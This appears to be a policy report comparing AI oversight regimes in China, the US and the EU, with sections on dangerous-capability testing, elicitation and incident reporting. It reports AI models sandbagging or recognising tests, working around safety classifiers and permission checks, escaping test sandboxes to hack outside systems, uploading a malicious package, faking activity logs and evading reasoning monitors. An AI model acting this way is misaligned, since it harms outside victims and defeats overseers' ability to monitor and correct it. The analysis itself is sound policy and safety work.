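One example of such a test is an "uplift trial" of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic described in April 2026. An uplift trial compares people who have an AI model's help with people who do not. This one, reported in the model's system card, a document that sets out a new model's abilities and test results, examined whether the model could help biologists write a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Anthropic considers the task representative of the specialised knowledge needed to work with catastrophic biological agents.

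The participants had PhD-level training in biology but no expertise in bioweapons or biodefence. Six had only the internet, ten had help from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had help from a version of Mythos Preview without its safeguards. Each participant had 16 hours. The model also tried the task five times on its own, with extra software tools. Graders checked every protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would ruin the procedure.

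Participants using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those using Opus 4.6, and did significantly better than the internet-only group. The model working alone averaged 4.0. Nobody produced a protocol that would have worked, and the best one written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures. Anthropic's threshold for a "notable" result was an average below 1.8, which the model did not meet.

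This is fairly reassuring about attackers with less training, who would probably do worse than the biologists. Even a perfect protocol would be difficult to carry out in a laboratory. But twelve people are a small sample. If none of them succeeds, the true success rate for similar people could still be as high as 22%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

Other tests were more concerning. Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94 on two long virology tasks, above Anthropic's threshold of 0.80 for each. More than a dozen experts tested how much the model could help with weapons, and their median rating was 2 out of 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time.

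Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview could significantly help someone with basic technical training make and use a known weapon. The model did not reach the benchmark in the uplift trial, but the trial was one piece of evidence among several, and Anthropic decided to apply strong safeguards anyway. These included classifiers, which are programs that screen exchanges with the model in real time, and controls on who could be exempt from them. Anthropic also judged that the model fell short of a higher threshold, for help with novel weapons.

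### Why testers look for a model's best performance

An average score is a good guide to what an ordinary user will get from a model, but not to what an attacker can get by retrying, rephrasing, adding tools and keeping only the best answer. Evaluators try to do the same, which they call elicitation. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview search tools, removed its safeguards and refined the prompts after failures. On the automated tests, Anthropic reported the highest score from several versions of the model saved during training. The Code requires signatories to be at least as good at elicitation as the attackers they are worried about.

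A model can look much more capable when it gets several attempts at a task instead of one. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares companies' practice with the Code, mentions "pass@5" results. These count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. A model that solves a task 20% of the time would have a pass@5 score of about 67% if the attempts were independent.

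The same arithmetic applies to safeguards. Suppose that a safeguard fails on 1% of harmful requests, independently each time. It scores 99% on an average test, yet someone who tries 500 times will get through at least once with a probability of:

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3%

The attacker would have an even chance of success after 69 attempts. To keep the chance of any success in 500 attempts below 1%, the safeguard could fail only about once in 50,000 requests. To demonstrate that by random sampling, a developer would need about 150,000 attempts without a failure.

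The outcomes of real attempts depend on one another. The same request may fail every time, but a person who learns from each refusal may succeed in far fewer than 500 tries. The operator of a hosted service can suspend an account after a few suspicious requests. For these reasons, a developer learns more from skilled people who try to defeat a safeguard than from a large random sample of attempts. The Code requires this kind of adversarial testing, and Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways past its classifiers.

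Anthropic's virology trial only partly followed the principle. It tested the model at its strongest, but applied its threshold to the participants' average. One flawless protocol among eleven poor ones could have left the average well above 1.8, although an attacker needs only one. In a separate trial on planning a biological catastrophe, Anthropic used a better rule, under which a single credible plan from any of the ten participants could have counted as notable. Graders found no plan that was both likely to succeed and much improved by the model.

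Preparing for the worst case can also inconvenience ordinary users. In its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), Anthropic accepts that its cybersecurity classifiers for Fable will block some harmless requests. That tradeoff is reasonable if the danger is a mass-casualty attack, but it would be a poor way to handle everyday mistakes.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

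The American laws don't require an official to approve the thresholds a developer sets. The developer can change them later, as long as it publishes the new framework and its reasons for the change.

Anthropic changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons during 2026. In April, the threshold covered any model that could "significantly help" capable teams make and use weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. Anthropic admitted that, read very literally, this already described Mythos Preview and many other models, because they made such teams more productive. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. By September, a model had to be able to replace one of a small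 number of world-leading specialists to cross the threshold, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 could not.

The change was smaller than the two wordings suggest, because in April Anthropic was already interpreting the threshold as help comparable to constant access to a world-leading expert. The company also restricted Mythos 5.1's help with dual-use biology, meaning research that could serve either medicine or weapons, even though the model was below the threshold. These facts weaken the suspicion that Anthropic changed the threshold because its models were approaching it. But the restrictions were voluntary, and a competitor could adopt the same threshold without them.

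A company also decides whether a test result means that a model has reached a threshold. In a September test on running online influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared too easy for current models and used simulated people as targets. Both objections are sensible, but they leave open whether the model has reached the tier.

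Defenders of company-set thresholds argue that numbers fixed by legislators would soon become obsolete, and the evidence supports them. Mythos Preview beat the best human results on every task in Anthropic's automated suite for AI research, so the suite could no longer show that a model was below the level of concern. A statute that named those tasks would already need rewriting. This is a reason to have thresholds that can be revised quickly, but a regulator could set and revise those too. The EU has moved partway toward regulator-set thresholds by requiring signatories to its code of practice to send the AI Office their full frameworks and justify in detail why each model's risks are acceptable.

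### Abilities that tests miss

When a model fails a test, the testers learn only that it could not do the task with the tools, prompts and computing power they used. Someone with a different setup may get it to succeed. Anthropic disclosed in the Mythos Preview card that, late in its evaluations, it had discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's capabilities.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment posted on the forum LessWrong, finds a possible example in Anthropic's later testing. The task was to model and design RNA sequences. Human participants had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens, which would cost a customer $50. The reviewers estimate that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources and suspect a larger budget would have raised its score.

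The reviewers also criticised how much depended on a few experts. Only three assessed Mythos 5.1's help with chemical weapons. Two gave it 3 out of 4, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. If one of the two had also given it 0, the median would have fallen from 3 to 0. The reviewers nevertheless agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed the threshold for novel weapons. They were more troubled that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks, although outside testers had examined other risks, such as its ability to act autonomously.

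Other companies may test less thoroughly. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed such a trial for only one of seven leading developers, Anthropic. These trials are slow and expensive, and the Code mentions them only as one example of a suitable method.

The best defence against a missed ability is to apply safeguards before anyone has proved that the ability exists. For known weapons, Anthropic treats its recent models as able to help a person who has basic training, even though it isn't certain that they can. The Code's safety margin serves the same purpose, because it must allow for weak elicitation and for improvements after the test. Neither approach helps much with a danger that nobody has thought of. The Code requires some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, but testers may still miss it.

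### Models that recognise a test

Models increasingly recognise that they are being evaluated. A model that does so might behave better than usual, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills ("sandbagging"). The Code lists the ability to recognise an evaluation as a possible source of systemic risk and requires signatories to minimise deception during testing.

Running more tests does little to solve this problem. Suppose a model tries to evade its controls in 1% of cases when it believes the situation is real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises none of 1,000 tests, they should reveal about ten attempts. If it recognises 95% of them, the expected number falls to 0.5, and there is a 61% chance that the testers see no attempts. If it recognises every test, they will see none, however many tests they run.

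A model can also underperform without any plan to deceive. The version of Mythos 5.1 that Anthropic used for many of its biology tests was supposed to have no safeguards, but it still occasionally refused or did poorly on hazardous tasks. Anthropic believes the effect was too small to change its conclusions.

The opposite mistake, treating a real situation as a test, has already caused harm. In 2026, Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests after being told they were in a simulation. Anthropic believes that cutting the test environments off from the internet, as intended, would have prevented this, but it also found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It has since tightened security in its test environments and set conditions for partners who test unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

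Defenders of testing point out that evaluators do not have to rely on a model's cooperation. They can train it further on a task, which makes a skill harder to hide, or study the activity inside the network for signs of deception. They can also compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary work. When Anthropic monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found no sandbagging, but it did find the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the exchanges it monitored.

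These replies are more convincing for weapons than for loss of control. Further training can show whether a model has enough knowledge of virology to be dangerous, but not how it will act when it believes nobody is watching. Monitoring the model's real work gives better evidence of that, but the model must already have access to real systems. Monitoring may also become less reliable as models improve. Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing covert tasks undetected, which the company takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

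## Approval before launch compared with published disclosure

A Chinese company cannot in practice open a public chatbot until the CAC has accepted its filing, whereas a developer in California can release a frontier model on the day it publishes a report about it. The dangers that worry each government would suggest the opposite arrangement, because a company can correct a chatbot's bad answers about politics after launch, but nobody can reverse an epidemic that a model helped to start.

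### From application to launch in China

A company normally begins with the algorithm filing, which Bit Wise's sources described in 2024 as largely a formality. A public chatbot or image generator then needs a second, much harder filing. The company submits a safety self-assessment, its service agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It also opens test accounts so that officials at the CAC's provincial office can question the model. If they dislike the answers, the company retrains the model and tries again.

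The procedure was poorly formalised when Bit Wise investigated it. Some lawyers said the CAC had hired outside agencies to do the testing. Sources disagreed about whether provincial offices ran tests or only forwarded the papers to the central CAC, and practice may have differed by province.

Once the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) accepts a service, it adds the service to a national list. Its latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), reports a total of 1,245 filed services by 31 October 2026. Local offices had registered another 955 apps and functions that call a filed model.

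Earlier totals from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) show how the pace has changed:

| Period | New filings | Per month | New local registrations | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 446 | 37 | 330 | 28 |
| January–June 2026 | 240 | 40 | 163 | 27 |
| July–October 2026 | 257 | 64 | 357 | 89 |

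Most of the recent growth is in local registration, the lighter procedure. One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling with the number of applications and considering reserving the thorough review for riskier models. Local registration now has some of that effect.

These totals do not show how long a company waits. At the latest pace, a queue of 200 applications would take about three months to clear, but the CAC's notices do not give the size of the queue or say when companies applied. The best evidence of delay dates from May 2024, nine months after the Interim Measures took effect, when the news site 36Kr counted 305 Chinese models and estimated that about 45% had completed filing. Research institutes had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to open them to the public. Even if none of those 60 had filed, more than 100 of the other models had not completed filing.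 Some of these were probably stuck in review, though others may have had only business customers.

### Whether filing is a licence

Two scholars of Chinese AI policy quoted in Bit Wise disagree about whether filing amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many companies now merely register their security assessments with local CAC offices and do not need a licence. Matt Sheehan concluded that regulators treat the process like licensing, because they withhold acceptance until they are satisfied with the model. Bit Wise's account of repeated testing supports Sheehan's view for public chatbots, while Zhang's description better fits apps that use local registration.

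The word "filing" still matters legally. Under China's Administrative Licensing Law, a departmental rule such as the Interim Measures cannot create a new licence. Where that law applies, an agency normally has 20 working days to decide, with a possible extension of ten, and must give written reasons for a refusal. A refused applicant can appeal or sue.

Filing for a public chatbot is therefore in effect a licence, but without these protections. A lawyer told Bit Wise that it isn't really possible to fail, because a company that does not pass adjusts its model and applies again. A company stuck in repeated rounds may then have no refusal to challenge. The CAC publishes only its acceptances, so outsiders cannot tell how many companies gave up.

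### What Western developers publish and report

California's SB 53 requires a large developer of frontier models to keep a safety framework on its website and review it at least once a year, but no official has to approve the framework. By the day it releases a new model, the developer must also publish a transparency report that covers the model's intended uses, its catastrophic-risk assessment and any work by outside evaluators. The developer can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger public safety or national security, as long as it explains the redactions where possible and keeps the full text for five years. It can release the model even if the results are alarming, unless doing so would break its own framework.

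New York's RAISE Act will work in much the same way from January 2027. The EU's Code of Practice relies less on public disclosure, since a signatory must publish summaries of what it sends the AI Office only if they would help to assess or reduce systemic risk. A developer does not need the AI Office to approve its report on a model. It can deliver the full report up to 15 business days after release if it supplies an interim version on time and is acting in good faith.

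The deadlines for reporting serious incidents differ considerably:

| Regime | Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| California | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| New York | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU Code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
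| EU Code | A death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The EU deadlines are for a first report. If the incident continues, the developer must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

Under California's definition of an incident, a developer must report the theft of a frontier model's weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. By then, the thief may have had the model for months. The EU's five-day reporting rule is more sensible because the authorities have the best chance of limiting the damage while they still know where the weights might be.

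The maximum penalties also differ widely. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish a required document or report an incident, making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or not following its own framework. It exempts false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. New York's limits are on the same scale. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the EU limit would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's limit for one violation.

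### Who can stop a release

The power to demand information is different from the power to punish a lie, and neither lets a government stop a release:

| | To be told | To punish a false statement | To stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | CAC receives filing documents and test accounts | CAC can cancel a filing obtained with false documents and fine the company up to 100,000 yuan, about $14,000 | CAC can withhold acceptance or suspend a service |
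| California | Public reports; incident reports and quarterly summaries to the Office of Emergency Services | Attorney General can seek penalties | No power under SB 53 |
| New York | Public reports; incident reports to the state | Attorney General can seek penalties | No power under RAISE |
| EU | AI Office receives reports and can demand more | Commission can fine the developer | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but does not approve models in advance |
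| US federal government | Mostly voluntary agreements | General criminal law on false statements to the government | No general power over releases, but Commerce can use export controls |

The European Commission's powers go much further than disclosure, though many people would use that word for both the EU's system and California's. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself and order a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also take a dangerous model off the market before anyone is hurt, although a recall would come too late for an open-weight model.

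The Commission's first chance to use these powers arose from incidents in which AI agents escaped from tests and hacked outside organisations. It sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October and may open formal investigations in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent the requests and was still assessing the replies.

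Any case would have to overcome the AI Act's exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that lawyers disputed whether the Act applied. Stanciuc relates that people familiar with the plans told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Act gives the Commission some support, since Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to address risks that stem from "development" as well as from sale and use. The exemption also excludes "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a planned trial outside the laboratory, which does not describe an accidental escape. If the exemption applies, the Commission's strongest powers will start only when a model reaches the market, even if the model has already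 done harm.

### Washington's voluntary review

An executive order on 2 June 2026 followed unease within the Trump administration about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos, according to the Miami Herald. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Tom's Hardware reported that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days.

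The order's section on frontier models expressly avoids authorising any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the government already had voluntary agreements to test models before release through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department stopped a model that was already on sale. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that a directive received on 12 June barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer to comply, so the use of a power over exports cut off Americans too.

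Anthropic said the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable's safeguards, but said the method turned up only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. The government may have had evidence it did not share.

The order clearly existed, however. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter of 30 June from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, telling Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" to export the models. The restrictions had lasted 18 days. Commerce lifted them after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. A legal alert on Mondaq called the order the first known American use of export controls against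 a particular frontier model.

OpenAI's next release, GPT-5.6, was also slower. In late June, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI limited it to organisations the government had vetted. The Miami Herald reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI executives said the voluntary framework did not yet exist, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. The restrictions were gone by 8 July. A White House official told Axios that the administration had not given OpenAI clearance, because "no such permission is required or granted" (*Scoop*, 2026).

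The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls these steps a de facto licensing regime. That fairly describes June 2026, when one company had lost access to its market and its main rival was letting officials vet customers. The regime may not be permanent. No statute requires the next developer to seek approval, and a company that refuses can't be sure what will happen to it. But the companies that signed the administration's voluntary accord have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

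The United States thus has an arrangement similar to China's, in which officials deny that they issue licences but companies wait for their approval. China's process is far more routine, covering hundreds of services a year and giving applicants a written standard to follow. Only the American government and the companies it consults can see the classified test that determines which models need review.

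### The three bills in Congress

The three federal bills would replace this improvised system with law. All of them would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ on what a developer must do before release, as Hashim and colleagues explain:

| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Sen. Adam Schiff | Rep. Lori Trahan | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
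| Before release | Developer needs approval | Evaluation; no binding federal safety standards | Model must meet federal safety standards |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Distinctive feature | Full licensing system | Least prescriptive rules | Testing before internal use; possible limits on the growth of capabilities |

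Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect turn the Trump administration's current approach into law, though companies would at least know when they need permission. They consider SAFE the strongest bill, partly because it would also let people sue developers over a model's unintended actions. Most of SAFE's measures would take 18 months to come into force, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. The government might therefore be able to halt a model long before it had standards for judging one.

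FRONTIER shows how quickly the debate has moved. It came from a June draft that would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. When Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the bill in July, it centred on independent audits and transparency reports. The revised version would let officials block a model and would leave stronger state laws in place, but Obernolte has not signed on to it.

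### The case for approval and the case for disclosure

The best argument for requiring approval before launch is that a fine comes too late to prevent a mass-casualty attack. Disclosure might prevent the attack if it embarrasses a company into delaying a dangerous model, or if an outside expert notices a flaw in the company's report. But the expert sees the report on release day at the earliest, and a million-dollar penalty is unlikely to deter a company with billions at stake.

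Some leading developers accept this argument. The Decoder reported that OpenAI has proposed mandatory testing by CAISI before the most powerful models go on sale. Anthropic, which objected to the June directive, still said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law. These companies may also expect to cope with an approval system better than smaller rivals, so their support does not prove that the system would work.

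Delay is the most obvious drawback of requiring approval before launch. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, warned that Washington's limits on new models could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. A month's delay would matter to a company in a close race, and could hold back better safeguards as well as new abilities. But Chinese companies also wait for approval at home, although Bit Wise thought some might launch abroad in the meantime. An American system could also cover far fewer products than China's. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on OpenAI's proposal, counted roughly five frontier laboratories, so a regulator with a fixed deadline would have a manageable number of models to review.

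A harder problem is whether the regulator would know enough. The institute points out that an approval requirement would work only as well as CAISI's staff and tools allow. Supporters of FRONTIER want a market of independent verifiers. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that backs the bill, argues in a statement on Capitol Releases that technology moves too fast for fixed rules. Private verifiers could hire specialists more easily than a government agency, but they would have a reason to please the companies that pay them. The institute thinks that, with so few laboratories, government testing might be faster as well as more independent.

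This problem also helps explain why China can run an approval system for hundreds of services. An official with a test account can judge a chatbot's answer about Taiwan in a minute. Approval is needed more when a model might help someone make a virus, but specialists may take weeks to judge whether it could, and they may still disagree.

Disclosure has the clear advantage of letting outsiders check the regulator as well as the company. A scientist can criticise a published framework but not the CAC's private tests or the NSA's classified ones. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because a full account of how a model passed a bioweapons test could help an attacker. California also exempts incident reports from its public records law. A regulator can still publish its decisions and the general reasons for them, but neither the CAC nor the Commerce Department did so in the cases described here.

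An official who can block a model for safety reasons can also block it for political ones. TechRadar asked whether American reviewers would start looking for other "issues" once they had access to the models. Anthropic had also clashed with the Pentagon before the Commerce Department acted against it. This doesn't show that the June directive was retaliation, but a company in Anthropic's position has trouble showing whether it was when the government does not give its reasons.

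The risk of abuse is a stronger objection to informal approval than to approval itself. A statute could limit review to the few most capable models and to named dangers such as weapons and loss of control. It could give officials 30 days to decide, require written reasons and allow a quick appeal to a court. These limits would make misuse of power easier to prove, though they would not stop a determined government. American officials have already shown that, without such a statute, they can take a model away from every customer by sending a letter.

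## Which risks each regime can detect or stop

A government may be able to detect a risk from an AI model without being able to constrain it, or the reverse. Someone has to look for the risk with a test that would reveal it, and someone needs the legal power and practical means to intervene in time.

A government can detect a risk without having a clear way to stop it, as the release of Kimi K3 by the Chinese developer Moonshot shows. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, reported on 23 July that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July and did publish them that month. The evaluators had found the problem in time, but neither government had an obvious legal power over a release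 in China.

### A political rumour produced at scale

Suppose someone uses a chatbot to write thousands of posts claiming that a regional bank has run out of money. China's rules handle this case best. Article 4 of the Interim Measures bans false and harmful information, and the filing standard requires the provider to test for it. The provider's filters and monitoring staff can catch requests as they arrive, and it can add the bank's name to its keyword list the same day. Article 14 requires the provider to stop generating illegal content, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities.

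The writer could avoid all this by running a downloaded model. Detection would then depend on the social media platforms, which check their users' identities.

A more serious problem is that officials decide what counts as a rumour. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for making false statements after he warned colleagues about a SARS-like illness, which turned out to be Covid-19. A system that suppresses rumours quickly will also suppress some accurate warnings, including warnings of the mass-casualty events that Western lawmakers fear.

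California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act would not apply to a rumour campaign that set off a bank run, even if the run cost $1 billion, because a person directed the campaign and the model neither helped with a weapon nor escaped anyone's control. In the EU, the Code of Practice requires developers to assess the risk of large-scale manipulation before release. A particular rumour would mostly fall under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks to public debate.

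### A companion chatbot that harms a minor

A companion chatbot plays the part of a friend or partner, and the harm it does usually builds up over weeks. A child may come to depend on it, or may confide thoughts of suicide and get a bad reply.

China's rules address this danger, but the tests they require are poor at detecting it. Article 10 of the Interim Measures requires providers to guard against minors' over-reliance, and the filing standard lists danger to physical or mental health among its 31 risks. But a company needs only 20 test questions on that risk, and testers mark each answer separately. Every reply in a six-month conversation could pass while the child stops seeing friends. The CAC can suspend the service once someone complains, but it is much less able to detect the harm.

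SB 53 and RAISE do not address chatbots that encourage self-harm. One child's death is far below their threshold of 50, and such a chatbot has not evaded its developer's control. California addresses this danger in a separate law, SB 243, which requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and lets injured people sue. New York also has a law on companion chatbots.

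The EU's AI Act bans systems that exploit a person's age to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. If the underlying model has systemic risk, its developer may also have to report a death under the Code of Practice, which gives signatories ten days to do so. As Kodama and Chen explain, signatories must tell users and the companies that build on their models how to report incidents, so the developer has some chance of learning about the death.

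### Weapons assistance from downloaded weights

If someone downloads a model, removes its safeguards and asks for help with a pathogen on a private computer, no regulator will see the request. The useful time for a regulator to examine the model is before the developer publishes its weights.

A signatory to the EU's Code must test whether its model helps with biological or chemical weapons, and the Commission can restrict a model it considers too dangerous. Under SB 53, the developer decides whether to publish the weights. China's filing test barely covers weapons, and a developer that publishes weights without running a service does not have to take it.

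Chinese developers can voluntarily have their models tested for dangerous abilities. DeepSeek commissioned the tests in Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) but had no say over how Concordia ran them or what it concluded. The model beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks and might reduce the knowledge a person needs for tasks such as laboratory troubleshooting. But its dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best open models, so its weights probably gave attackers little they could not already get.

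The results for safeguards were worse. When attackers adapted their prompts to the model's defences, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. The provider's guardrails raised the scores under attack by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology, but someone who downloads the weights runs the model without those guardrails.

#### What government evaluators measured

Western governments have tested Chinese models mainly for general ability and hacking skill. In November 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it was released. In April 2026, CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.

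AISI found a smaller gap in hacking. In its 70 tests of narrow cyber skills, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier (reported in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

The joint study tested Kimi K3 on a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which matters more to a persistent attacker than the average. The simulation was easier than a real attack because nobody defended the network and its designers had built in a route to the end.

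In a second test, models had to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome in any of the 41 tasks. The best American models, with their safeguards switched off, achieved it in 20 on average.

These evaluations are good evidence of how far Chinese models trail American ones, but the Kimi K3 study covered only cyber abilities, so it could not have revealed any dangerous abilities in biology. Chinese institutions have done some similar work. The government-affiliated China Academy of Information and Communications Technology tested 15 Chinese code-writing models in 2025 and rated two as high risk, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code.

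### An autonomous cyberattack

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google entered real outside systems during tests. That summer, OpenAI agents taking an internal hacking test left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. About 700 agents joined the attack, trying to get the test's answers, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

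KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. The victim's security team therefore detected the intrusion first, without the help of any AI law.

California officials said OpenAI had no duty to report the attack on Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Most incidents that SB 53 covers involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the attack caused none of these.

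SB 53's testing exclusion is probably narrower than KQED reports. KQED says it expressly covers the kind of test OpenAI was running, but Kodama and Chen explain that it concerns tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking. In late August, after Snow had testified, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This makes the argument for a duty to report stronger than it looked in early August, though lawyers could still dispute whether the faked logs show enough added catastrophic risk to fall under SB 53's rule on deceptive models.

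California can also seek penalties if OpenAI broke its own published framework, and Attorney General Rob Bonta has opened an investigation. Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. That is plausible, because the bill would have required developers to report a model that acted autonomously without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

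The EU's Code suits the case better because it gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and sets no minimum number of casualties. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the AI Office documents voluntarily before it sent its formal requests, but the office found the documents insufficient, according to Constantin. Stanciuc reports that the Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU. At least one other incident did. OpenAI agents hijacked a German website in May, according to a Reuters report cited by Mission Local.

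The AI Act's research exemption is OpenAI's best defence in Europe. It applies less well to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, because OpenAI was releasing that model to customers during the same weeks.

A Chinese developer in OpenAI's position would have had nothing to report under the Interim Measures, which do not apply to internal tests. In September 2025, TC260 issued emergency guidelines for companies that run AI services. They cover AI-generated cyberattacks, divide incidents into four levels of severity and recommend automatic monitoring of a service's inputs and outputs. If the attacking agent were already a public product, the CAC could order the company to suspend it, a faster remedy than any in SB 53.

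Stopping every model that can hack would also deprive defenders of useful tools. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, to analyse the intrusion because more tightly restricted American models proved less useful, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

### A model that misbehaves during internal testing

Developers can miss serious misbehaviour in their own tests for months. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure. It describes a search of about 141,000 records of tests in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet. The search missed some relevant records, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to 481 million records and found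 nothing else as serious.

In the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic's pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. A type of monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the incident because it treated the model's claim that the systems were simulated as true. Other monitors, which can block actions as they happen, would have caught it.

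SB 53 did not require Anthropic to report these incidents either, according to Mission Local. For incidents the law does cover, the 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, so it never starts for a developer that doesn't search its records. California can't use the quarterly summaries it receives to catch this, because developers write them. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

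Employees may be a better source of warnings than incident reports. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage risk when they report to the Attorney General or federal authorities, if they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. They can report before anyone is hurt, and can raise problems that would never qualify as reportable incidents. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. The EU's AI Office has an online tool for whistleblowers.

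#### Tests by outsiders

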